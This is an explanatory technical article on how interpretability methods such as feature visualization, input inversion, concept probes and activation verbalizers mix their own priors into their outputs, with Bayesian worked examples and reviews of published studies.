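# How much of an interpretability output comes from the method's prior and how much from the model

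## Why an interpretability output is partly the method's own assumption

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks work internally. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. A unit is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number it takes for a given input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list, or vector, that a layer produces. These numbers are unlabeled, so to learn what they represent in the network under study, called the target model, a researcher has to turn them into something a person can read, such as a picture, a concept label, a reconstructed input or a few sentences. Every method for doing this adds some of its own assumptions to the result.

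Activation maximization produces an image by raising the activation of one unit in a network. The researcher picks the unit, starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The network stays fixed. Many papers call the finished image a feature visualization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images and found a cell in its visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles.

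Concept probing produces a label. The researcher collects inputs with and without a property that has a human name, such as prompts that a chatbot refuses and prompts that it answers, records the activations, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the property from them. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that something earlier in the network could drive both the activations and the refusal. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a person or a language model names the directions only afterwards.

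Input inversion tries to recover a particular input from the activations it caused. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) searched for an image whose activations matched the original's. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) trained a second network to map activations back to images, and this network recovered colours and rough contours even from the first network's final class probabilities.

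In activation verbalization, a language model called the verbalizer receives an activation in place of the numbers that normally represent a word, and writes a description of the activation or answers questions about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) added another model that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The paper scores the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean.

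### Why the network does not settle the answer

A toy unit that adds the brightness of two pixels has an activation of 10 for the pixel pairs (5, 5), (10, 0) and (3, 7). If a method has to return one pair for an activation of 10, a preference for smooth images gives (5, 5) and a preference for images with few lit pixels gives (10, 0). The activation determines only the sum, so the method's preference determines which pair it returns. Real networks have this problem on a much larger scale. CaffeNet, the image classifier in most of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, takes in 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, which is more than 150,000 numbers, and each unit reduces them to one number.

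Looking at a whole layer instead of one unit still leaves much of the image undetermined. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its activations in the next-to-last layer nearly equalled those of the second. To a person, the altered picture still looked like the first photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed four different reconstructions of one image, all from the same 1,000 activations. Some of this information is lost because of what a classifier is trained to do. A network that recognises a fox from any angle and in any light has to discard the angle and the light, so if a reconstruction shows them, they came from something other than the activations.

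Activation maximization also has a problem when its search is unconstrained: it produces images that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing recognizable. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues show, the classifier labels a field of fine-grained noise "bell pepper". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found the same noise in *Feature Visualization* and concluded that a useful picture needs some added constraint. The usual one is a regularizer, a penalty that favours some outputs over others, for instance by penalizing sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. The paper places the options on a spectrum from least to most constrained: no constraint, penalties on fine detail, small random shifts and rotations, image generators trained on real photographs, and choosing images from a dataset instead of synthesizing them.

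Stronger priors make the images more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell how much of each image came from the model. Olah and his co-authors warned in 2017 that with a trained generator it may be unclear what came from the model and what from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues, who built such generators, raise the same problem, though they found that theirs could also produce blurry, cut-up and colour-swapped images, so it did not make every image look like a realistic photograph. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) gives the difficulty of separating the two contributions as its reason for using as weak a prior as possible.

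Verbalizers have the same gap, but it is harder to notice because their English is fluent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their training objective requires a description to be readable, or even to relate to the content of the activation. The readable English comes from a warm start, in which the verbalizer learns to imitate text summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and from a penalty on drifting from that start. To test how much the warm start matters, Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one system on ordinary summaries and another on summaries they had told Claude to make false. The two systems explained nearly the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the first system's claims as true of the source text, against 0.7% of the second's.

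The two sets of descriptions differed greatly in accuracy but fitted the activations about equally well, so the fit could not show which set was more accurate. Both systems did tend to quote the last word of the text correctly, and Zhang and Turner suspect that this detail accounts for much of the reconstruction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved, so a better fit does not guarantee more accurate text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists the verbalizer's language-model priors among the possible sources of such claims, along with limited training data and the information that a short text has to leave out.

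### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Probability theory has names for the two contributions. The prior is how probable a method treats each possible output before it consults the target model. Sometimes a researcher wrote it down, and sometimes it sits in the method without anyone having chosen it. A regularizer counts as one, since a penalty on an output works like a low prior probability. The likelihood is how well each possible output fits what the target model computed. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, and the method takes its reported output from there. For two competing hypotheses the rule is short:

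posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a verbalizer has two candidate readings of an activation, "the text is about a dog" and "the text is about a wolf". Dogs appeared nine times as often as wolves in its training text, so the prior odds are 9:1 in favour of dog. The activation is twice as probable if the text is about a dog as if it is about a wolf, so the posterior odds are 18:1 and the probability of dog is 18/19, or 0.947.

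A reader who sees "dog" with 95% confidence will naturally take it as a finding about the network. Yet with even prior odds the same activation would have given 2:1, a probability of 0.667. With prior odds of 1:9 the method would have reported a wolf, at 0.818. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, and the sum lets one divide up the credit:

ln 18 = ln 9 + ln 2, or 2.89 = 2.20 + 0.69

The prior supplied 2.20 of the 2.89, which is about 76% of the confidence, and the activation supplied the other 24%. (This takes the 9:1 as given. A range of defensible priors would give a range of answers.)

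The percentage split works only for the odds between two stated hypotheses, so there is no single figure for an output such as "dog". Suppose there is a third reading, C, "the text is about a fox", and the priors of A, B and C are in the ratio 9:1:9 and their likelihoods in the ratio 18:9:1. Reading A still beats B by 18:1, and it also beats C by 18:1. The prior contributes 76% of the confidence in dog over wolf but none of the confidence in dog over fox, because dog and fox have equal priors. The percentages also stop being meaningful as shares when the prior and the evidence disagree. If the prior favours A by 9:1 and the activation favours B by 3:1, A still wins by 3:1, and the same arithmetic gives the prior 200% of the confidence and the activation minus 100%.

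An whole image or paragraph can be compared with an enormous number of alternatives, and the split between the prior's contribution and the model's is different for each one. "The prior made 76% of this picture" therefore has no definite meaning. A researcher can still choose a detail and an alternative to it, such as the same picture with and without eyes, and work out how much the prior and the model each favoured one over the other.

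### What the researcher wanted to know

Whether the prior contaminates an interpretability output depends on the question. Asking what a unit responds to covers every possible input, including patterns that no camera will ever record. If we instead ask which natural-looking input the unit responds to most, we consider only a small part of that space and need a prior to define "natural-looking". The prior is then part of the question, so it should influence the answer.

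Mahendran and Vedaldi openly chose natural-looking images, reasoning that a network trained on photographs is essentially "unspecified" outside them, so its behaviour on static may not matter. Olah and colleagues similarly argue that the unconstrained patterns are interesting but do not show how the model works in real life.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), however, make a good case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that priors on explanations hide features that are meaningful to the model. They altered each photograph in a labelled set, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class. They then relabelled every photograph with that other class, so the whole training set looked wrongly labelled to a person. A new classifier trained on it still reached good accuracy on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.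 The tiny patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes, and ordinary training picks it up. For a researcher who wants to know everything a unit responds to, a clean picture of a pepper can be less faithful than a noisy one. This doesn't mean all of the noise is informative, since Olah and colleagues trace part of it to the way some common network layers pass gradients back to the pixels.

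One way to avoid relying on a regularizer is to train the network differently. Engstrom and colleagues trained classifiers to give stable answers under small changes to the input, and activation maximization on these classifiers produced recognisable pictures without a regularizer. They describe this training as a prior on the features that the network learns. The human preference is then part of the network being studied, instead of being added by the visualization method. This helps anyone who can choose how to train the network, but it does little for someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

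A verbalizer's output can also reflect its own knowledge rather than the target model's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, distinguish what the target model knows from what anyone could work out from its input text. In one of their experiments, the verbalizer had learned facts about invented people and the target model had not. Given the target's activations for those people's names, one verbalizer named the right favourite food 45% of the time, where a faithful account of the target's knowledge would have scored zero. The correct answers came from the verbalizer's own knowledge, so they were true of the people but false as descriptions of what the target model knew.

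Nobody can judge the prior's share in an output until the researcher states what question the output answers. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating three things. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to estimate a causal effect, such as changing an activation and watching the output. The equivalence class is the set of answers that fit the available evidence equally well. For the toy unit with an activation of 10, that is every pair of pixel values that adds up to 10. For a feature visualization, an accurate caption might be "of the images this generator can draw, the one that excites the unit most". That caption can be true even if "this unit detects dogs on grass" is not, because the grass may be there only because the generator learned from photographs of dogs on lawns.

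### Failed searches, chance and the reader's eye

An output can also mislead for reasons unrelated to a prior, and a longer search, more runs or a more careful reader may then help. None of these removes the prior's influence, because when several outputs fit the network equally well, even a perfect search returns the one the regularizer penalizes least.

Optimization failure means that the search stopped at a poor solution. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, show how to rule it out. Starting from noise, they adjusted images and sounds until the activations at one stage of a network matched those of a natural example. They kept a result only if the match was far closer on three measures than the match between random pairs of training examples, and if the network put the result in the same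 class as the original. Correlations were typically close to 1. Yet people who sorted the images into 16 categories did little better than chance on those made from the latest stages, and the small remaining differences in match quality did not predict which images people could recognise. The searches had therefore succeeded, and the unrecognisable images are good evidence that the activations do not determine the image.

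It can be hard to tell a search method from a prior, though. Olah and colleagues sped up their search with a change of coordinates that slows the growth of fine patterns. They could not tell whether the search reached the same image sooner or was led to a different one. If it was led to a different one, the search method was acting as an unstated prior.

Nguyen and colleagues report that activation maximization often converges to similar images from different random noise. This similarity doesn't show that the network was responsible for what the images share, because all the runs also use the same regularizer and search algorithm. Starting from different photographs reveals more. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), images for the class "reel" (the fishing kind) that started from a picture of a fish gained more fish and no reels. A researcher who used only one starting point might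 never have learned that fish excite that unit.

The reader's assumptions also affect how an output is interpreted. Olah and colleagues discuss a unit whose picture shows eyes and downward curves, so a reader would probably guess that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they made the search produce several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The unit responds mostly to fur, and the head was a guess based on a single picture. However, forcing images to differ can itself introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

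A reader's expectations can also enter before anyone reads the output, through the person who built the method. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" that has to happen before intuition has anything to work on. People keep the regularizers whose pictures look right to them, and other people then find the pictures convincing. The expectation is then part of the prior, and showing the pictures to more readers who share it will not reveal this.

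## Writing down the assumptions in activation maximization and input inversion

Researchers use activation maximization and input inversion for different questions, but the search is the same. In both cases it looks for the image x with the highest score:

score(x) = fit(x) − λ × R(x)

Here fit(x) measures how well the image agrees with the target model, R(x) is the regularizer, and λ is its weight. In activation maximization, the fit is the chosen unit's response. In inversion, it is how close the image's activations are to the recorded ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who ran both tasks with a single algorithm, measured closeness as minus the squared distance between the two activation vectors, divided by the squared length of the recorded vector.

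If both terms of the objective are log probabilities, adding them applies Bayes' rule, and the image that maximizes the sum is the most probable one under the posterior. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) spells out the prior that a regularizer implies, in which an image's probability is proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Each one-unit increase in the penalty λR(x) therefore makes an image about 2.7 times less probable under the prior.

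### The weight is an assumption too

Nothing in the network fixes the scale of a unit's response, which is not a log probability. Suppose image A gets a response of 12 and a penalty of 3, while image B gets a response of 10 and no penalty. For the same network, A scores higher when the penalty is weighted by λ = 0.5 (10.5 to 10), but B scores higher when λ = 1 (10 to 9).

The size of a unit's response is also partly arbitrary. In many networks, a unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doubles its response without changing the network's outputs. If λ stays the same, the regularizer then counts half as much relative to the response, which can change the picture.

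Class outputs are a partial exception, since a classifier converts them into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues base their 2019 probabilistic account of activation maximization on these probabilities, but they set separate sizes for the step towards the class and the step towards realistic images, which reintroduces the free weight. Many researchers also skip the conversion and maximize the raw class outputs, which gave Olah and colleagues better-looking images in *Feature Visualization*.

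For inversion, the squared distance penalizes small mismatches only slightly, so someone has to choose how close the match must be. Mahendran and Vedaldi set this with a constant, C, which multiplies the fit term rather than the regularizer. Its default was 1, and they used 100 for two older, hand-designed image descriptors. If the fit is converted to a probability, an image that produces no activation at all is only 2.7 times less probable than a perfect match when C = 1, and about 10^43 times less probable when C = 100. In their tests on a middle layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, good-looking reconstructions needed a small C, and therefore a strong prior.

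If a method returns only the best image, multiplying the fit and the penalty by the same number changes nothing. A method that draws random samples from the posterior needs the overall scale as well. Zhou and colleagues sample from

posterior(x) ∝ prior(x) × exp(β × response(x))

and β can change what a reader concludes. For one feature, their images at low response levels showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings. At high levels they showed a tennis ball, on more varied backgrounds. A reader who saw only one end of the range would call it a court feature or a ball feature, depending on a number that the researcher picked.

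### What each device makes probable

Most of the hand-designed techniques in feature visualization date from before 2018, and many are still in use. Some are priors in the strict sense, but others change the fit or the search, and a researcher who writes down only the penalty terms will miss those.

| Device | Where it enters | What it makes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty (sum of squared pixel values) | Prior | Low-contrast images near the average colour |
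| Total variation (sum of the jumps between neighbouring pixels) | Prior | Flat patches of colour |
| Blurring the image at every step | Prior, unstated | Smooth images with soft edges |
| Random shifts, rotations and rescalings | Fit | Patterns that still excite the unit when moved slightly |
| Fourier parameterization | Search | Broad shapes, if the search stops early |
| Starting image | Search | Images that resemble the start |

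Using an L2 penalty amounts to assuming that each pixel value follows a bell curve centred on its value in the average image. This is a strange model of photographs. Its most probable image is a blank field, but an image drawn from it at random almost always looks like static because each pixel varies independently of its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of gap a typical-set mismatch, where the most probable point of a high-dimensional distribution can look nothing like an ordinary sample from it.

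How sharp an edge looks in a reconstruction depends partly on the exponent in the penalty. Suppose a row of pixels goes from dark (0) to light (1). Total variation is 1 whether the change happens in one jump or in four steps of 0.25. If the penalty squares each jump first, the sharp edge still gives 1 but the gradual one gives 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so blurred edges become more probable. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both versions. The unsquared one left isolated spikes in the image, so they squared the jumps and accepted more blur.

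*Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) shows that blurring the image after every step acts like the squared-jump penalty. For a small blur of width σ and a step size τ, the equivalent penalty weight is about σ²/(4τ). Halving the step size while keeping the blur therefore doubles the weight of the prior, and a researcher could easily do this thinking it was a routine adjustment to the search. Blurring only the update has a weaker effect, because each change passes through the filter once instead of again at every later step.

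Jitter, the random shifting of the image during the search, belongs with the fit. Mahendran and Vedaldi define it as averaging the fit over shifted copies. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again. The search then favors images that still excite the unit when slightly moved or distorted. That is often a better target, but by design it excludes any pattern that works only at one exact position.

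Olah and colleagues sped up their search by changing coordinates to a Fourier parameterization, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. They rescaled the waves so that the fine ones changed more slowly, and they took the correlations between colours from the training photographs. In theory this leaves the best image unchanged, but their evidence on whether it acts as a prior in practice is mixed. The search was still improving after exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was merely slow, but the rescaling still reduced fine noise with every other regularizer switched off. Their pictures come from 2,560 steps, so they don't show what the search would have added later.

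The starting image also acts as a prior, because a local search ends near where it began if a good enough image is nearby. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from random noise so that the recorded activations would be the only information about the original image. Some later work started from an average of real photographs, which makes the pictures more coherent but adds information that didn't come from the activations.

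Simple features seem to need less help from regularizers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features inside the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, first ran a naive search on early layers, without the full set of regularizers. Five random starts produced pictures much like feature visualizations from older classifiers.

### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO, the method introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, fixes every magnitude at its average over the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and searches only over the phases. It has no λ, and its only random alterations are cropping the image and adding a little noise at each step.

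Olah and colleagues' parameterization, when applied to a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network), produced pictures with far more energy at high spatial frequencies than photographs have. This failure motivated fixing the magnitudes, which makes such an excess impossible. The method leaves the phases free because, in experiments, people recognized objects mainly by phase.

Written as a prior, MACO treats every combination of phases as equally probable and gives zero probability to any image whose magnitudes differ from the average. This assumes little about content, since it includes nothing about dogs or grass, but it restricts texture so strictly that it excludes nearly all real photographs, because hardly any have exactly the average magnitudes. If a unit responds best to plain, evenly spaced stripes, MACO cannot produce an image of the stripes alone, because it must also include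 every other wave at its average magnitude.

### Searching inside a generator: DGN-AM

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced DGN-AM, a method that replaces hand-designed penalties with a trained image generator.

1. Take CaffeNet and cut it off at a late layer called fc6, which turns each photograph into a code of 4,096 numbers.
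2. Train a generator to turn the codes back into images. Its training rewards images that are close to the original photograph, that produce similar features, and that a second network cannot tell from real photographs.
3. Freeze the generator and choose a unit in the target model, which may be CaffeNet or another network.
4. Generate an image from a code, feed it to the target model, and compute how each number in the code should change to raise the unit's response.
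5. Change the code accordingly, with a penalty of 0.005 times the code's length.
6. Clip each number in the code to between 0 and 3σ, where σ comes from the spread of that number over real photographs. Repeat from step 4.

The prior on a code y is then

log prior(y) = −0.005 × ‖y‖ if every number is within its range, and −∞ otherwise

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. (The 2019 survey describes this penalty as a Gaussian prior, which would need the length squared. The 2016 formula doesn't square it.) Any image that the generator cannot draw also gets −∞. An image for CaffeNet has about 150,000 numbers and the code has 4,096, so the generator's images form a thin surface within the space of possible ones.

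Several assumptions are not in the formula. The researchers ran a random search over the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the settings that gave the highest-quality images. They reported no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was, so choosing settings by appearance added a human preference that did not come from the unit's response.

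They chose the generator the same way. Generators trained on earlier, convolutional layers typically produced repeated fragments of objects, while those trained on fc6 and the layer after it produced coherent objects, and fc6 looked best. The paper concludes that the classifier had learned the overall structure of objects, and supports this with a test on networks trained on altered photographs. The comparison of generators alone could not have shown this, because coherence changed with the generator while the target network stayed the same.

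The generator's pictures were best when the target was CaffeNet and worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different architectures. Someone comparing the networks from these pictures might conclude that ResNet had learned vaguer concepts, when its pictures were worse because the generator had learned from CaffeNet's features.

### Diffusion models as priors

Recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. There are two main ways to include the target model in this process.

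The first is to search for a text prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a sentence that has blanks in it. BERT, an older language model, fills the blanks, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the image is fed to the target classifier. The method then adjusts a string of numbers placed in front of the sentence so that BERT chooses words whose images activate the target unit more strongly. Finally, a vision-language model writes a report on what the images have in common. The biases of BERT, Stable Diffusion and the vision-language model all affect the result. A smaller restriction is that the prompt can only contain words found in the vocabularies of both BERT and Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which only partly overlap.

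Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, guides the diffusion model directly, with no prompt. They applied it to features that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent image model. At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished image, computes the feature's response to that estimate, and nudges the image to raise the response. This nudge approximates the exact correction, which nobody can compute. The method switches the nudge off once the response passes a cap. It defines the response as 30% the strongest activation anywhere in the image and 70% the average over the image, partly because that mixture suppresses repetitive textures. A list of the method's assumptions should include the approximation, the cap and this definition of the response, as well as the diffusion model.

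Six raters, four of them human, scored how clearly each method's pictures of 100 features shared a concept. The human average was about 2.9 out of 4 for EnergyDPS and about 2 for two other methods. A prior made of photographs helps with clarity whatever the feature is, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the pictures are more accurate. One of the other methods was labelled MACO, but the paper describes it as adjusting pixels directly, so it may not be the phase-only method. Zhou and colleagues say readers should understand the explanations relative to the chosen prior. When they swapped in a diffusion model trained only on faces, a score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

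### Penalties and prohibitions

Evidence can outweigh a soft penalty but not a hard constraint. An image with a penalty of 20 has prior odds of about 1 to 500 million against an unpenalized image, but it still scores higher overall if its fit is better by 21. An image that violates a hard constraint has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is zero however well it fits.

Many methods mix the two. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave bright pixels a rising penalty and also set a maximum brightness with an infinite cost beyond it. DGN-AM has a soft penalty on the code's length, a hard limit on each number in the code, and a hard limit to what the generator can draw. EnergyDPS is soft on paper, because a diffusion model gives most images some tiny probability, and stronger guidance did move its samples steadily further from the diffusion model's ordinary output. (Zhou and colleagues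 also use the words "hard" and "soft", but for whether every image must reach a set response or only the average.)

A hard constraint sometimes shows up as a failure to excite the unit. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one DINOv3 feature, its best image reached a response of 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. They suspect that no prompt words could describe the feature, but they also found the search unstable, so it may have missed words that would have worked. A high response shows that the generator can draw something that excites the unit, but the unit may respond even more to things the generator cannot draw.

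### Inverters that learn their prior

A classifier discards fine detail, and Mahendran and Vedaldi openly stated that their regularizers were meant to "partially recover" it by restricting the search to natural-looking images. Dosovitskiy and Brox wrote no regularizer. They trained their inverting network to minimize the squared error of its reconstructions, and the best possible reconstruction under that objective is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the activations, weighted by how common they are.

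The toy unit from earlier adds two pixels. If half the training images with an activation of 10 are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), the trained inverter returns (5, 5), which is not in the training set. If (10, 0) is three times as common as (0, 10), it returns (7.5, 2.5). The activation is 10 in both cases and only the training set has changed.

Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted three hand-designed descriptors that they had computed from real greyscale images, so the descriptors contained no colour. The inverters still produced colours. They often got sky, sea and grass right, left some areas grey, and were occasionally wrong. The inverters for the different descriptors usually agreed about the colours, and that agreement cannot have come from the descriptors. This is a good reason not to trust a detail merely because several methods trained on the same photographs produce it.

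Averaging blurs the details that the activations don't determine, so a reader can at least see where the result is uncertain. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributed the over-smoothed results of earlier inverters to averaging and trained a sharper one. DGN-AM took its generators from this work. The sharper images look better, but a reader can no longer see which details were guesses. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) criticized such inverters for returning a single image when a range of plausible inputs would be more informative.

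Newer decoders also depend on their training data. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) uses a trained decoder for the features of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. Researchers had thought such decoding impractical because DINOv2's training encourages it to ignore changes of colour. The decoder is accurate on images like those it was trained on, but may distort colours in others. This could be because it fills in some of the colour based on its training data, or because it decodes unfamiliar features incorrectly.

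Some methods give the decoder information beyond the representation. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) edits an image's representation and decodes the result with a diffusion model, which also receives a second code computed from the original image. The decoder reconstructs the original when the representation is unedited, but this doesn't show that the representation contained every detail, because some details could have come from the second code.

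Text inverters follow the same logic. A researcher trains a language model to write out a passage from its embedding, a vector that summarizes a text, or from a recorded activation. Training rewards the probability that the inverter gives to the correct passage, so an ideal inverter learns

P(text | vector) ∝ P(text in the training data) × P(vector | text)

Suppose "the flight leaves on Monday" and "the flight leaves on Tuesday" give the same vector, and the first is three times as common in the training data. The ideal inverter assigns Monday a probability of 75%, and if it prints only its most probable text, it prints Monday every time. The prior has no effect only when the vector determines the text, as the activations of some language models do.

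### The case for a learned prior

Olah and colleagues warn that a learned prior can make it unclear what came from the model. This applies to both generators and trained inverters. The specific risk they name is misleading correlations. Weaker regularization avoids these, but its results are less connected to how the network behaves in use.

There is still a good case for learned priors. Hand-made penalties are also priors, and poor ones, as the static produced with the L2 penalty shows. Their effect also depends on the network. Baust and colleagues reconstructed images from one classifier's activations and checked whether a second classifier recognized them. For reconstructions from VGG19, total variation scored 44% and a filter that smoothed both the image and its updates scored 14%. For DenseNet121, the filter did better, scoring 10% to total variation's 6%.

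A trained inverter can also recover information that a search with a hand-made prior misses. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search lost the colours and positions of objects when inverting the higher layers of AlexNet, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverter recovered them. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple green or blue, the inverter still recovered the new colour from the final layer, so the colour was not just inferred from the image's content.

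Realism is poor evidence of whether an image's content comes from the prior or the model. The MACO paper excluded learned priors from its benchmark because they force images to look natural, which automatically improves their realism scores. The same caution applies to the image-quality scores on which EnergyDPS outperformed competing methods.

The dispute matters most for background details. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that if a picture made to excite the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass than if we had found a photograph of a mower on a lawn that excites it. The argument is reasonable if the prior contains nothing about lawns. When Baust and colleagues visualized "king crab" with only smoothing filters and a jitter of two pixels, some of the pictures seemed to include people holding the crab, as in many of the training photographs.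 Smoothing and jitter contain no information about people, so if the shapes are people, they came from the network. But DGN-AM's generator learned from photographs in which mowers stand on grass. It may add grass whether or not the unit responds to it, so the researcher still has to measure the unit's response to a mower without grass.

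## Writing down the assumptions in concept probes, sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers

In methods that produce labels or sentences, which have no penalties on pixels, most assumptions enter during ordinary preparation, when researchers choose which concepts to label, which examples to collect, how to build a dictionary, or which text a verbalizer should imitate.

### Concept probes

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose the concept, the labelled examples, the type of probe and the penalty on its weights. The choice of concept works like a hard constraint. If they label photographs for "dog" and "grass" but not "fur", no probe will report fur, even if fur is what the network represents.

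The labelled examples also affect which concepts a method reports. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept the target model and the method the same and changed only the photographs. The target was a classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene, and the labelled photographs came from one of two collections, ADE20k or Pascal. They tried three methods:

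- A linear model predicted the classifier's output from the concepts in each photograph. With ADE20k it explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal it gave plaything and road.
- NetDissect, which labels single units, gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units. One unit was a pool-table unit according to ADE20k and a horse unit according to Pascal.
- TCAV finds a direction in the space of activations for each concept. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k and Pascal directions was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

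Most of the units in the NetDissect result did not simply have two good labels, because the label from the other collection usually scored below NetDissect's cut-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the result comes from differences in what the collections contain. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and only the Pascal explanation of "corn field" included dogs. They recommend using labelled photographs that resemble the target model's training data.

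The low similarity between the TCAV directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because two directions for a concept can differ even if both predict it perfectly. Suppose two units have equal activations in every photograph. A probe that uses only the first unit has weights (1, 0), and one that uses only the second has weights (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, yet the probes make identical predictions.

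When the examples don't determine the direction, as here, the penalty does. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it favours spreading the weight over both units. As with pixels, the L2 penalty amounts to a bell-curve prior, here centred on zero for each weight. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is 1 in both cases, so it favours neither.

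Ramaswamy and colleagues put an L1 penalty on their linear model to limit the number of concepts in each explanation, which helps readers. In their study with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32. But a classifier may depend on hundreds of things, and in that case a short list reflects the penalty more than the classifier.

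A concept can also be an unlikely ingredient of the class it supposedly explains. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. It is doubtful that a network recognises bathrooms by first finding objects that are harder to recognise. (The test of difficulty used features from a different network, so it doesn't prove that the target model found these objects hard.)

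### Choosing a probe by its marginal likelihood

Researchers have long disagreed about how flexible a probe should be. A linear probe misses any property that needs a curved boundary, while a large neural probe can memorize its examples. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose letting Bayesian model selection decide. They treat the activations and the probe as a single model and score the pair by its marginal likelihood, also called the evidence:

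p(labels | activations, P) = ∫ p(labels | f) × p(f | activations, P) df

Here f is the set of a probe's outputs on the examples, and P specifies a prior over probes, such as "linear, with this L2 penalty". The integral averages over every probe that P allows, weighting each by its prior probability. In ordinary probing, researchers report only the probe that fits best.

A small example shows why averaging penalizes unnecessary flexibility. Four verbs that are each past or present have 16 possible labellings. Suppose a simple type of probe can produce 4 of them and a flexible type can produce all 16, each with equal probability. If the correct labelling is among the simple type's 4, the simple type scores 1/4 and the flexible type scores 1/16. Otherwise, the simple type scores zero and the flexible type still scores 1/16.

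Immer and colleagues tested linear probes and neural probes with one or two hidden layers, with penalties of varying strength. They took the best-scoring probe for each kind of activation and compared the scores over 28 language tasks. Random vectors never beat trained representations, although they had matched or beaten them in some earlier probing studies. Linear probes rarely scored best on tasks about single words and grammatical links. FastText, an older method that ignores context, scored higher than the language model BERT on some tasks, including all the single-word tasks in Turkish.

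On two of the sentence tasks, the trained representations scored only slightly above random vectors. The best probes on those tasks were linear and may have learned little more than to predict the most common answer.

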